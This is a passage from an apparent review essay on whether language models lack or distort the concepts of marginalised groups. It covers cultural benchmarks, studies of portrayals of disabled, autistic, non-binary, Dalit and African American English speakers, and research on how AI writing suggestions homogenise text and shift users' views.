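Chiu and colleagues suspect that multiple choice lets models guess. They found that a program could answer 40 percent of the questions correctly without reading them, by picking the option whose vector was most similar to that of the country's name. This supports Arif and colleagues' finding that multiple choice overstates how well models answer open-ended questions. But the stricter version, which requires four correct judgments per question, also exaggerates the difference. A model that makes each judgment correctly 88.5 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 61 percent of the time (0.885⁴ ≈ 0.61).

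Models did worst on questions with more than one right answer, averaging 21 percent in the strict version, compared with 50 percent on the others. For example, Chinese people use both chopsticks and spoons every day, but a model may mark only chopsticks as correct. This looks more like distortion than absence, because the model identifies the most familiar fact about the group but treats it as the only correct answer.

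*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests models on etiquette from 75 countries. GPT-4 turned rules from the Cultural Atlas, which CultureLens also used, into 2,633 very short stories, and the model being tested has to say whether the behavior in each is acceptable. In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed it. This is not acceptable in Egypt, where a guest should leave a little food to show that the host provided plenty.

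Some prompts named only the country, and others stated the rule. Even with the rule, the best model was right less than 82 percent of the time, compared with more than 95 percent for two graduate students. Missing knowledge can't explain the errors the model made with the rule, because the prompt contained everything it needed.

Some of the labels may explain part of the shortfall. In a story for Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house when another friend arrives, and Alex offers the newcomer some food. The correct label is "neutral" because the rule being tested is about complimenting the food. A model that called Alex's behavior acceptable would be marked wrong, though most people would surely agree with that answer.

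### Scores in 2026

The exam-based tests are close to saturation, the point at which the strongest models all score too high for a test to distinguish them. Claude Mythos 5 scored above 90 percent on Global MMLU, INCLUDE and MILU (a set of exam questions in Indian languages), according to Anthropic's results as copied by a commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) had already called MMMLU, another translation of MMLU, saturated.

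OpenAI built IndQA as a harder replacement. It has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians speak. The 261 Indian experts who wrote the questions also listed what a good answer to each should include or avoid, with points for each item. A model uses these lists to grade open-ended answers, so the models being tested can't guess among options.

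According to the website Parameter, GPT-5 scored below 40 percent on IndQA. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models at the time had failed, so the low score partly reflects how the questions were chosen and doesn't measure what share of an educated Indian's knowledge GPT-5 had. It also can't fairly be compared with other companies' scores, because OpenAI didn't filter the questions against their models.

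| Test | Model | Score (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global MMLU | Claude Mythos 5 | 93.2 | |
| MILU | Claude Mythos 5 | 92.9 | |
| INCLUDE | Claude Mythos 5 | 90.5 | |
| BLEnD, Persian questions | Claude Opus 4.1 | 76 to 90, by topic | |
| CulturalBench, multiple choice | o1 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| CulturalBench, strict version | o1 | 61.4 | 92.4 |
| NormAd, rule stated | best model tested | under 82 | over 95 |
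| IndQA | GPT-5 | under 40 | |

The Persian results come from *TARAZ* (2026), which also found that two other sets of questions about Iranian culture were harder than BLEnD's. The CulturalBench and NormAd scores come from old models, and current ones would probably do much better.

Developers seem to publish more about exams than about everyday life. The multilingual part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the next version, covers only Global MMLU and MILU. That it omits INCLUDE doesn't show that Anthropic considers that test solved. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers may also drop a test because of its cost or because its results are unflattering.

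### African languages

A model can have a high average score across languages and still do poorly in some of them. AfriMMLU, the test that Lundin and colleagues used to study tokenization, is a translation of part of MMLU into African languages. The 11 models they tested, from 2024 and early 2025, scored an average of 30 percentage points lower in these languages than in English. o1 had the smallest gap, 15 points (75.6 percent against 90.6 percent in English).

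The gap for o1 was 11 points in elementary mathematics, 19 in geography and 22 in microeconomics. The questions were the same in every language, so o1 evidently had the information to answer many of those it got wrong in the African languages. These gaps mostly measure skill in the languages. They show that the model serves Hausa speakers worse than English speakers, but not that it lacks any concept Hausa speakers have.

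Indigenous languages of the Americas and Australia do not appear at all in Global MMLU or BLEnD.

### Separating language skill from local knowledge

A model may answer a question about Nepali festivals incorrectly in Nepali because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it processes Nepali poorly. *The Masked Advantage* tries to separate these explanations with two sets of multiple-choice questions. The neutral questions come from Global MMLU and need no local knowledge. The local ones come mostly from exams in each country, and native speakers confirmed that they depend on local knowledge. Zhang, Fei and colleagues gave both sets to 79 models in English and in 13 other languages.

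They couldn't simply compare percentages, because one set might be harder than the other. Instead they used an item-response model, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It works rather like rating a high jumper. When the model's ability equals the difficulty of the question, it has an even chance of getting it right. When its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 percent. Each language model gets four ability scores for each local language, one for each combination of question set and language. From these the researchers calculate three gaps:

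- skill gap = ability on neutral questions in the local language − ability on them in English
- local gap = ability on local questions in the local language − ability on them in English
- knowledge gap = local gap − skill gap

For Telugu and Nepali, the average skill gap is −1.22 and the average local gap is −0.27, so the knowledge gap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. Suppose a model has a 75 percent chance of answering a question correctly in English. The skill gap would reduce that to 47 percent, and the local gap would reduce it to 70 percent. Switching from English to Telugu or Nepali therefore lowers accuracy much less when the question is about local matters.

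| Languages | Skill gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

The knowledge gap was positive in 98 percent of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can retrieve local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that weak skill in the language usually hides this advantage. If they are right, a wrong answer in Telugu is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and improving its Telugu might be enough for it to answer correctly.

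There is a problem with the subtraction, however, because a model can get a positive knowledge gap without any local advantage. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 80 percent of neutral questions and 30 percent of local ones when they are in English. Suppose also that it loses a third of those answers, in both sets, when the questions are in Telugu. It guesses at the rest and gets a quarter of them right. If all the questions within each set are equally difficult, the results would be as follows:

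| | Correct in English | Correct in Telugu | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions | 85% | 65% | −1.12 |
| Local questions | 47.5% | 40% | −0.31 |

The knowledge gap comes to 0.81, even though switching to Telugu reduced both kinds of knowledge by the same proportion. When a model knows little about a place, switching languages can reduce that knowledge only slightly, and the small drop counts as an advantage in the subtraction. The item-response model also doesn't correct for lucky guesses, which narrow the gap further on the harder set. The published gaps could therefore be partly due to how little the models know about a place in any language.

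Translation may have inflated the knowledge gap too. The neutral questions were written in English and the local ones in the local language, so anything lost in translating either set would favor the hypothesis. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers check the English versions of the local questions and kept only the good translations. Memorization could have a similar effect, since a model may have seen MMLU in English and the local exams in their original languages during training.

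The 98 percent also leaves out the models and languages with the worst problems. Zhang and colleagues excluded any model that scored 35 percent or less on any set. They also chose no languages from the lowest of six levels of online resources, which contains 88 percent of the world's languages, according to work that Lundin and colleagues cite. The sets for some of the languages they did include are small, with 129 local questions in Telugu and 73 in Japanese.

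The results for four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are more convincing because they don't depend on the subtraction. These models answered local questions better in the local language than in English for most of the languages. They probably have some knowledge that is easier to reach in the language it was written in, which supports the second view for facts that appear in exams. The results don't measure the models' total knowledge, since a model could answer better in Telugu than in English and still lack most of what Telugu speakers know.

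### Whether the tests measure culture

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman object that knowing facts about a group is different from cultural competence, and their objection applies to most of these tests. A tourist, for example, can learn about the tissue packets in Singapore in a minute. Rao and colleagues make a similar complaint about earlier tests, so they wrote stories in which a model has to apply a norm. Chiu and colleagues responded by letting people choose their own topics instead of working from a list. Italians wrote heavily about food (39 percent of their questions), while Israelis wrote more about religion (24 percent). These changes make the tests more realistic, but each question still has a short answer settled in advance, and a choice of four options can't capture what *sunsum* means to an Akan family.

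Most of the tests name the country in the prompt. Mor-Lan and colleagues object that this hides what a model assumes when nobody tells it where the user lives. So the scores are better evidence of what models know than of what they do by default.

Critics also say the tests treat each country as a single culture. *BLEnD*'s own data support this criticism, since on average only 3.2 of the five people from a place gave the most common answer to a question. Myung and colleagues present this as a sign of real diversity, and they accept any answer that a local person gave. They also divide some countries, reporting separate results for West Java, Assam and northern Nigeria.

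To build CulturalBench, Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of five annotators agreed on an answer, which reduced more than 3,000 questions to 1,696. This rule no doubt removed some badly written questions, but it would also tend to remove questions about practices on which a country's majority and minorities differ, and those practices matter most for marginalized groups. If the same annotators provided the human score, the rule also helps to explain why that score is so high. Chiu and colleagues did look for annotators of a particular ethnicity or region when a question was about, say, African Americans or Wales, and they allowed several answers to be correct.

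Critics also say that results from values surveys like those Tao and colleagues used change with the wording of the prompt. Even exam scores can change with it. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, Aya Expanse 32B scored 50 percent when the instructions were in the language of the exam and 60 percent when they were in English, with identical questions. A model's answers about values could easily shift as much, since those questions have no factually correct answer. Test makers can try several wordings and report all the results, as Romanou and colleagues did. GPT-4o's score varied by only about a point in the same comparison, so stronger models may be less sensitive to wording, at least on questions of fact.

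Many of these problems would be smaller if members of a community judged whole answers instead of only supplying the answer key. IndQA comes closest to this because its experts decide what each answer should contain. They include a chess grandmaster, an actor and screenwriter with more than 750 films, and a Tamil poet who campaigns for caste equity. Such people know a lot about Indian culture, but few can speak from experience about being, for example, a domestic worker.

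The right judges are hardest to find where they are most needed. Myung and colleagues usually recruited participants through an online platform, but had to find them on their own for eight places, including Ethiopia, Assam and northern Nigeria. For North Korea, they could not find enough people who had spent more than half their lives there.

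## What tests with marginalized groups within one language show

English speakers have written a great deal about disability, autism and being transgender. If models misdescribe these groups in English, the cause can't be a shortage of English text, though it might be a shortage of text by the groups' own members. Many members of these groups also know the models well. According to *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), disabled people took up language models early and used them intensively. It summarizes earlier studies in which blind users treated ChatGPT as "the king of knowledge" and disabled focus groups found models' writing subtly offensive and reductive.

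### Speaking for a group

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested whether a model that speaks as a member of a group sounds like the members or like outsiders imitating them. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Members answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers also told four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models) to speak from the perspective of a group member, such as a non-binary person living in America. The questions covered what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today, political opinions, and whether a message was toxic. For each group, members, outsiders and each model gave 100 answers apiece.

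Their main measure of misportrayal turns every answer into a vector and compares two distances:

lean toward outsiders = distance to the nearest member's answer − distance to the nearest outsider's imitation

If the result is positive, the model sounds more like the imitations. Five other measures use shared words, average distances or a five-point summary of each answer. With four models, that makes 24 comparisons per group and question. The table gives the number in which a model was significantly closer to the outsiders, for the groups that Wang and colleagues single out:

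| Group | What life is like (of 24) | Political opinions (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White people | 23 | 15 |
| People with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary people | 16 | 32 |
| Generation Z | | 27 |
| Women | | 26 |

Identity made little difference to anyone's answers on the toxicity questions. When GPT-4 was prompted to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer included the phrase "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

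White people have the highest count, so models can sound like outsiders about a dominant group too. Wang and colleagues attribute this to writers rarely stating their own identity, so that a phrase like "a White person" or "a blind person" often comes from somebody else. Consistent with this explanation, replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually moved the models' answers closer to those of Black participants. The models had evidently learned something about how members of the group talk, but the group's label did not bring it out well.

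The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because they and the outsiders were both playing a role. Someone told to speak "as a blind person" will tend to mention blindness, while a blind person giving an opinion on immigration has no need to. Some of the resemblance between the models and the outsiders may therefore come from the instruction.

Wang and colleagues also measured flattening, where a model's answers for a group vary less than the members' own. On all four measures, nearly every model's answers varied less than people's for nearly every group. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five summary options. When answering as non-binary people, the models repeatedly described the hardship of having their pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant described using both "he" and "they". When the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more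 random, was raised, GPT-4's answers became incoherent before their meaning became as varied as that of people's answers.

Wang and colleagues blame flattening on a training objective that rewards the most likely text, but this explanation is doubtful. Suppose 70 percent of a group's members give one answer and 30 percent give another. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.88 bits, while one that assigns them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 2.00 bits. The objective therefore rewards a model for matching the variety in its training text. Post-training is a more likely cause, and they suspect it in the GPT models. If post-training is the cause, their prediction that newer models will have the same trouble is less certain for flattening than for misportrayal.

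### Explaining ableism to disabled people

In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), 130 disabled Americans and four models rated social media comments for ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. Disabled people gave the ableist comments an average of 7.15 out of 10. Llama (7.34) and GPT-4 (7.73) came closer to that average than people without disabilities did (6.19). Gemini rated the comments too low (5.49) and Claude too high (8.23).

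A model without the concept of ableism could hardly do this well, but the averages obscure some bad mistakes. Disabled people rated the comment "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Another comment pointed out that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people saw nothing ableist in it (1.33), but Claude rated it 6.6, apparently because it contained the word. A moderation system with this fault would silence people for objecting to insults. Some training filters similarly flag harmless mentions of transgender people.

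Another 40 disabled people judged the models' explanations and found them vague and clinical. One comment was that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines. Claude's explanation was that this treated disabilities as "mutually exclusive or monolithic", while a disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some sight. Claude had almost certainly learned this, since introductions to blindness cover it, but didn't use it. GPT-4's explanations averaged 12 words, compared with 35 for those by disabled people, which accounts for some of the vagueness. But Gemini's explanations averaged 33 words and participants liked them no better. Some of Gemini's explanations also invented a context for the comment.

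Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, got a result more favorable to the model when the judges did not know who had written what. They had 110 disabled people mark ableist passages in short stories, explain the problem and suggest a correction, and had GPT-4o do the same. Just over 100 other disabled people then compared the two sets of notes, believing that an AI had written both. They agreed with each set about equally (72.3 percent on average), but 44 percent preferred GPT-4o's notes overall and 23 percent preferred the human notes.

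The human notes were at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues told the annotators to write like a spell-checker and leave out personal anecdotes. They then merged the notes, using GPT-4o for a first draft, and resolved disagreements by including everything. Judges complained that the human notes were wordy and that the corrections didn't match the explanations, as one would expect from notes merged this way. Even so, the human notes used terms such as "inspiration porn" (presenting disabled people's ordinary activities as uplifting) and objected to "with autism" where many autistic people prefer "autistic". GPT-4o, by contrast, tended to write that a phrase "may reinforce stereotypes".

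GPT-4o had also written the stories, from a prompt asking for a short story about a disabled person doing a job or task. Smith and colleagues repeated the prompt until at least two of three disabled readers found the result ableist. In one story, a blind woman feels a sense of accomplishment at the smell of fresh coffee. When asked to criticize the stories, GPT-4o gave criticisms that were about as acceptable as those from disabled people. This is good evidence that a model can have a concept and not apply it to its own writing. We can't infer from it how often that happens, because Smith and colleagues kept only stories that readers had found ableist.

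### Advice and stories

Autistic people sometimes tell a chatbot that they are autistic in the hope of better advice. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested what this does in six models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. They collected 12 stereotypes of autistic people and wrote a dilemma for each, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks after a tiring day. Models then produced variations on each dilemma. The effect of disclosure is

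P(option | user says they are autistic) − P(same option | user does not)

Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining social invitations in 74.4 percent of responses when the user disclosed autism and 15.5 percent when the user didn't, a gap of 59 percentage points. The other five models had gaps of 41 to 53 points. In the dilemmas about trying something unfamiliar, disclosure increased how often DeepSeek advised sticking with a favorite by 73 points. Disclosure also made most models more likely to advise against going on a date. It made almost no difference in the dilemmas about intelligence, meanness and honesty.

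A gap may be appropriate, since a user who mentions autism presumably wants the model to take it into account. Wohn and colleagues therefore interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed with one another about the advice. One was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out, while another thought the advice made some sense. A third appreciated cautious advice because it might prevent burnout. One participant said that the advice "reads like neurotypical advice for autistics", and noticed that models praised other users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in. Several liked the concrete, step-by-step suggestions that models gave when users disclosed autism, and most said they would disclose it themselves. Participants judged the models less harshly after reading the reasons for the advice than after seeing the percentages alone.

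The stories in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (Gaba, Wall and colleagues, 2025) have a similar fault. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote about people in situations such as buying a car, going through college and applying for jobs. The character was a man, a woman, a non-binary person or simply "a person", with 40 stories of each kind. The researchers showed a selection to 25 people, nine of them non-binary or transgender. ChatGPT consistently used "they" for the non-binary characters and had the concept of misgendering, which came up in 13 places, whereas the men's troubles were mostly unemployment and rejection letters. Non-binary and transgender participants called the stories condescending and cis-centric, meaning written from the standpoint of people who are not transgender. One objected to "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle". Women in the study made much the same criticism.

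One participant suspected that the model would never write a transgender character unless asked. None of the 40 stories about "a person" seems to contain one, but only one or two people in a hundred are transgender or non-binary, so 40 stories are too few to test the suspicion. The participants also knew that ChatGPT had written the stories, and the interviewers asked them whether anything was offensive, which may have encouraged criticism.

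### Caste and dialect

Researchers have mostly tested models on caste without asking lower-caste people to judge the results. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* compares census data with more than 7,200 stories that GPT-4 Turbo wrote about weddings and other life events in India. Dominant castes and religions appeared in the stories far more often than their share of the population, even when the prompts encouraged diversity. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", the name for castes once treated as untouchable, and overwhelmingly named Brahmins, the highest caste, as clever.

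The completion about Dalits cleaning sewers is weaker evidence of bias than the one about Brahmins. Most sewer cleaners in India are Dalits, because caste forced the work on them, and a Dalit activist might write the same sentence in protest. Neither explanation applies to calling Brahmins clever. A sentence completion can't show whether a model understands caste as an injustice or merely repeats the hierarchy.

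Christopher reports in *OpenAI is huge in India. Its models are steeped in caste bias* that when Dhiraj Singha, who is Dalit, asked ChatGPT to polish the English in a fellowship application, it gave him the high-caste surname Sharma. Singha said that this "mirrored society". The application had not given his surname, so ChatGPT probably filled in a common one based on an "s" in his email address. An error like this requires no hostility, but it still presents a Dalit applicant as high-caste.

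Researchers can use dialect to test for prejudice without naming a group. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models text in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the writers. The models described users of African American English more negatively, matched them with less prestigious jobs, and sentenced them to death more often in invented murder trials. Yet when the researchers asked about Black people directly, the more recent models gave mostly favorable answers. Training on human feedback had improved these direct answers but had not removed the covert prejudice.

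Polite answers from a newer model are therefore no evidence that the prejudice has gone, and the studies in which group members judged models don't show whether it has. Wang and colleagues included one message in African American English, but only to ask whether it was toxic. The models they tested could also caricature Black speech. Llama 2, speaking as a Black woman, began most of its answers with "Oh, girl" and produced lines like "That's cray, hunty!"

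### Which kind of lack

Missing words explain very little of these results, because English has "misgendering", "infantilization" and "masking" (hiding one's autistic traits to fit in), and members of these groups use them. None of the studies examined the models' internal states, so they can't show whether a model fails to distinguish a concept from similar ones.

Several failures fit the view that models have the concepts but don't use them by default. Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, both early attempts to measure hermeneutical injustice in models directly, support this view. In *Prompt Engineering for Hermeneutical Justice in LLMs*, Sankara Subramanian Lakshmi (2025) had seven young adults with ADHD rate GPT-4o's answers to questions such as why many adults with ADHD struggle to keep a job. They rated the answers from 1 to 5 on clarity, fit with experience, tone,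 and recognition of structural barriers such as inflexible schools. With a plain prompt, the median was 4 on everything except structural barriers, where it was 2. When the prompt told the model to answer as a slow and thoughtful person, the median for structural barriers rose to 4. That instruction didn't mention schools or employers, so the model must already have had the concept of such barriers. Seven people are too few to measure the size of the improvement.

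The clearest example of an unused concept comes from autism. In 2012, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton coined the term "double empathy problem" for the idea that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people come from both sides. In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) ran 120 simulations in which GPT-4o mini played four people working together, one of them autistic, and then questioned each character. The model described the autistic characters as struggling and the others as responsible for accommodating them, which is the one-sided picture that Milton rejected. By contrast, in *NeuroWise*, Tang, Mo and colleagues (2026) built a coaching system around double empathy, and all its users rated it helpful. A model can apparently use the idea once designers supply it, but that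 doesn't prove it had the idea beforehand.

Distortion is the most common finding. The non-binary car buyer's gender takes over the story, and the autistic user is told to stay at home. Both responses use acceptable vocabulary but reflect an outsider's view. *Unheard and Misunderstood* (Zhang, 2025), the other Delft thesis, compares first-person ADHD stories by GPT-4o with Reddit posts. One Reddit user was furious at having had to ask for an evaluation for ten years. In GPT-4o's story about a late diagnosis, the news is "bittersweet" and the narrator is hopeful. Another Reddit user blamed hostile colleagues for trouble at work, while the model's narrator blamed her own wandering attention. People may be more likely to post when they are angry, which would exaggerate the contrast in tone but wouldn't so easily explain why the model leaves out the colleagues.

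Zhang also looked for experiences that the model had no words for and found none. As Zhang recognizes, such experiences may still exist, because a model that lacks a concept will usually write fluently about something else. A researcher therefore has to know beforehand which concept should appear to notice that it is missing.

### What a decisive test would need

A test that could separate the three views might go like this:

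1. Members of a group list concepts that they use, and the researchers check that most outsiders don't know them.
2. Members write situations in which a concept fits, and similar ones in which it doesn't, without using its name.
3. The model, some members and some outsiders respond to each situation. The researchers match the responses for length and format.
4. Other members judge the responses without knowing who wrote them.
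5. Where the model fails, the researchers name the group, then name the concept, and finally explain it.

If a model answers well once the prompt names the group, that would suggest it has the concept but doesn't use it by default. Fluent answers that members of the group reject would suggest the model's concept is distorted. If the model answers well only after being given an explanation, that would suggest it lacked the concept.

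Parts of this test already exist:

| Study | Concepts from members | Model free to leave them out | Members judge | Judges blind to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
| *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* | partly | no | yes | no |
| Smith and colleagues | partly | no | yes | yes |
| Gaba and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
| Wohn and colleagues | no | yes | yes | no |
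| Park and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |

Smith and colleagues came closest, but they asked the model to look for ableism, so they didn't test whether it would have raised the subject itself. Nearly all the models tested are at least a generation old. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) collected 576 responses from two newer models but apparently used language models to judge the responses.

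Researchers can find enough judges from some groups. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) gathered about 4,000 ratings and explanations of harm from disabled people in the United States and India. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a method for testing healthcare chatbots in which community members also help choose the questions. But judges from the same group often disagree. The disabled annotators in Smith and colleagues' study agreed only slightly to moderately, after allowing for chance, on which sentences were ableist. A test should therefore report the spread of judgments as well as the average.

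Recruiting judges from the affected group is harder when studying caste. *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (2024) warns that lower-caste participants may face discrimination or violence if they reveal their caste. It also objects to treating a few participants as spokespeople for millions. Judges could work anonymously through organizations they trust, but that would make it harder to check whom the researchers had recruited.

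The concepts most likely to be missing are also the hardest to test. "Masking" and "double empathy" appear in journals and on websites, so a model could have learned them in training. A concept that domestic workers use only among themselves would be a better test, but researchers could learn it only by asking the workers, and once the researchers published their test questions, later models could learn it too.

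## Whether models change the concepts people use

Hermeneutical injustice happens to people, so a fault in a model's concepts matters most if it reaches the people who use the model. Mollema's fear that cultures will gradually lose certainties of their own assumes that it does. The feared path runs roughly as follows:

1. Models give most users similar answers by default, and these answers reflect the outlook of dominant groups.
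2. Users adopt the wording or the ideas.
3. They publish what they write, so the web fills up with the same wording and ideas.
4. Developers train later models on the web, and the defaults become narrower still.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot about a boss like Carmita Wood's professor, and it suggests calling the problem a "personality clash". She uses the phrase in a forum post, other women pick it up, and the next model is trained on one more page that describes such conduct this way.

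The first step has good support. Models often give the American answer when nobody has mentioned America, and their answers to open questions vary little. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked four open models each of 100 open-ended questions 15 times. When the models reasoned in English, only 26 to 38 percent of the answers were distinct, or about four to six out of 15. When they reasoned in another language and then answered in English, the average rose to between 31 and 46 percent, so the models could produce more varied answers than they normally did.

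### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested the second step in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, wrote alone, while the others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o and could accept them with the tab key. The first festival the model suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something Indian.

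The average similarity between Indian and American pieces on the same topic was 0.48 when people wrote alone and 0.54 when they had AI suggestions (1 would mean identical). A classifier identified the writer's country 90.6 percent of the time without AI and 83.5 percent with it. For the leave emails, which rarely mention anything obviously cultural, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, so the suggestions evidently changed more than the choice of foods and festivals. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, because errors fell by about the same amount in both countries.

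To find out which group's writing moved toward the other's, Agarwal and colleagues compared people who had AI suggestions with people in the other country who wrote without them. Indians with AI moved toward unaided American writing more than Americans with AI moved toward unaided Indian writing, though both effects were small (0.22 and 0.12 standard deviations). Indians' heavier use of the tool may explain part of the difference, since suggestions supplied 53 percent of the text in the Indian essays and 42 percent in the American ones. The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat almost 7,000 pairs of essays as independent, although the essays came from only 118 people.

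The Indian texts also lost detail. One Indian who wrote about Diwali alone described worshiping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and worshiping cows. Another, who had suggestions, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Someone writing about biryani alone explained that the Malabar style uses nutmeg and goes with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while someone who had suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues see a Western gaze in the assisted versions. But the assisted Diwali piece also mentions lamps, fireworks and cleaning the house to welcome prosperity, and the unassisted biryani piece calls nutmeg "exotic". Different people wrote the pieces in each pair, and there is no count of how often such details disappeared.

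It is unclear whether the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indians who had suggestions picked sushi as a favorite food, and none of those who wrote alone did. Indian public figures appeared in 54 percent of the unaided pieces and 44 percent of the assisted ones. Differences this small could easily be chance. Even if someone writes a vaguer paragraph about Diwali with suggestions, that doesn't mean they have forgotten the goddess.

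### Wording and ideas

Other research also finds that AI makes writing more alike, but much of it provides little evidence about users. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most of the studies it reviews compared text written entirely by models with text written entirely by people. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts in the largest study of wording. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), they found that language models made style more uniform but left the core content the same.

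Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, tried to separate ideas from expression in an experiment with 644 writers, about half of them non-native speakers of English. Each writer completed the sentences "It feels like ___. This is because ___" for four experiences, such as the most boring class they had ever sat through. One group wrote alone. Another saw five complete suggestions from GPT-4o. A third group had to invent the metaphor and then saw five suggested explanations for it. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of all the others on the same topic in the same condition, so a higher number means less variety:

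| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor and the explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests only the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the AI suggested them and stayed almost as varied when it didn't. Non-native speakers' metaphors were more varied than native speakers', but this difference was no longer detectable when the AI suggested metaphors. The change in the gap was not statistically significant, so the result doesn't prove that the AI removed the difference.

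When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the measurement, the third group's answers also became more alike. They conclude that AI left the ideas diverse and made only the expression converge. But the model supplied reasons why a dull class feels like, say, a stalled elevator, and those reasons are ideas too. They may matter more than the metaphors as hermeneutical resources, since a metaphor helps other people understand an experience only if they can see what it is supposed to capture.

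The writers had an incentive to accept the model's help, because readers who didn't know about the AI rated the metaphors and explanations as more fitting when the model had suggested both. People can therefore benefit individually from a tool that reduces the variety of what they produce as a group.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. They found that its effect depended heavily on how people used it. About half of the 55 either didn't use it or used it only lightly, for information or criticism, and their essays resembled the control group's. The heavy users' essays were 68.9 percent more likely than the control group's to take no side. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and those with no strong opinion about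 money may have been more willing to let it write.

A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT, and had three models revise them using a human expert's comments. One student wrote that the perks did not outweigh the cons. Asked only to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the point by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent, mostly by turning first-person writing into impersonal prose. The students never saw these revisions and might have rejected them. The loss of the first person is still worrying, because Lin Farley's group found its concept by comparing first-person accounts.

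*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports the opposite result, judging by its title. The missing sources could matter even where variety increases, because readers can't trace an experience back to whoever first described it.

### From texts to minds

Texts can become more alike without anyone's concepts changing. *The convergence paradox* applies this point to the whole debate, arguing that homogenization is a property of a set of texts. In one well-known experiment, individual stories became more creative while the set became less varied.

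There is better evidence that writing with AI changes opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favor one side, and it influenced both their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

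The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the results show what a slanted tool can do, not what an ordinary chatbot does. People can also change their opinions without changing their concepts. For example, a person can change her mind about the death penalty and still mean the same thing by the term.

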